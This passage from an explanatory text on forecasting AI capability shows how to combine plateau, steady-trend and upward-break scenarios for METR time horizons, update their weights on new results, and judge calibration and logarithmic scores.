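The combined chance of any outcome is the weighted average of the three chances. For a horizon longer than a working year (2,000 hours), that is 0.25 × 0% + 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 82%, or 23%. The combined range runs from the value with 10% of the combined probability below it to the value with 10% above it.

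Averaging the ends of the ranges instead is a mistake. On the logarithmic scale, that would give 260 to 1,560 hours, exactly the range of the steady trend alone, so the forecast would no longer reflect the plateau or the break. The combined median is also almost the same as the steady trend's. The shapes differ only in the tails, so a forecaster should report the tails along with the median.

### Updating the weights

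New results should change the weights according to how well each shape predicted them. Suppose METR measures a horizon between 100 and 150 hours in March 2027, and the forecaster had calculated beforehand how likely each shape made such a result:

| Shape | Old weight | Chance given to the result | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 25% | 10% | 0.025 | 7% |
| Steady trend | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 74% |
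| Upward break | 25% | 25% | 0.063 | 19% |

Each new weight is its product divided by the sum of the products. The chance that the horizon is shorter than a working month at the end of 2027 drops from 26% to 9%, while the chance that it is longer than a working year drops only from 23% to 19%.

The calculation is much less decisive when measurements are poor. If METR's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, the three chances might be 20%, 35% and 25%, and the plateau would still have a weight of 17%.

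A plateau starting in late 2027 would have predicted the same March result as the steady trend, so the result is evidence only against an early plateau. The forecaster has to split the plateau hypothesis into early and late versions to avoid discarding both. All three shapes may also be wrong, which is a good reason to leave some probability for outcomes that none of them predicts.

### Medians that fall between two clusters

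The median is more misleading if new evidence rules out the middle shape. If the plateau and the break then each have a weight of 50%, the combined median is about 230 hours, but there is only about a 1% chance that the horizon will be between 160 and 320 hours.

Such a median is also unstable. It is about 130 hours with weights of 55% for the plateau and 45% for the break, but about 1,280 hours with the weights reversed. A change of ten percentage points in the weights would therefore make the forecast appear to have changed tenfold.

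The median forecast of an expert panel can hide the same kind of split. If half the experts expect a plateau and half expect a sudden transition, the median may be a number that none of them believes. Charting the individual forecasts, or reporting the chance of passing a few chosen thresholds, would show the two groups.

### How many forecasts it takes to check calibration

If a forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated, they contain the outcome about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts.

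If eight out of ten 80% ranges contain the outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, it still runs from 71% to 87%. If someone's 90% ranges contain the outcome only 80% of the time, a researcher needs about 70 resolved forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence.

These figures assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI progress rarely are. If models improve faster than expected in one year, forecasts of the time horizon, coding benchmarks and mathematics benchmarks will all tend to be too low. Twelve such questions might be only as informative as two or three independent ones. Farmer and Lafond faced the same problem because their 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily, so they simulated the whole procedure many times to see how much the errors could vary by chance.

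A single forecast of an unlikely event is even less informative. Planned Obsolescence also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. This almost certainly won't happen, since no model designed a useful evaluation in METR's November tests. But a forecaster who had given it a 1% or 30% chance would also have expected it not to happen.

A forecaster who always gives very wide ranges can also be well calibrated without helping anyone plan. A logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened, so it rewards ranges that are both narrow and right. On the March example, the steady trend would score ln 0.5, or −0.7, and the plateau ln 0.1, or −2.3. Totals over many questions can show who forecasts better, but with only a few questions, one surprise can decide the ranking.

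### Scenarios without probabilities

Some forecasters prefer not to assign probabilities to scenarios because the evidence for any particular set is so weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats a slowdown, continued progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as possible, but doesn't assign them probabilities. This avoids false precision, and a government can test a policy against each scenario.

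But a list of scenarios that covers every outcome can never be wrong, so forecasters can't learn from the result. It also doesn't help with decisions that depend on how likely each scenario is, such as how much to spend on preparing for an acceleration. Readers have to supply the probabilities themselves, and many will treat the middle scenario as the forecast, as happened with the solar projections.

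A forecaster can also give a range of weights. In the example for the end of 2027, suppose the weight of the plateau is between 10% and 50%, and the steady trend is always twice as likely as the break. The chance of a horizon above a working year is then between 15% and 28%. A planner who would act on a 10% chance can therefore act now, but one who would act only above 20% first needs a better estimate of how likely a plateau is.
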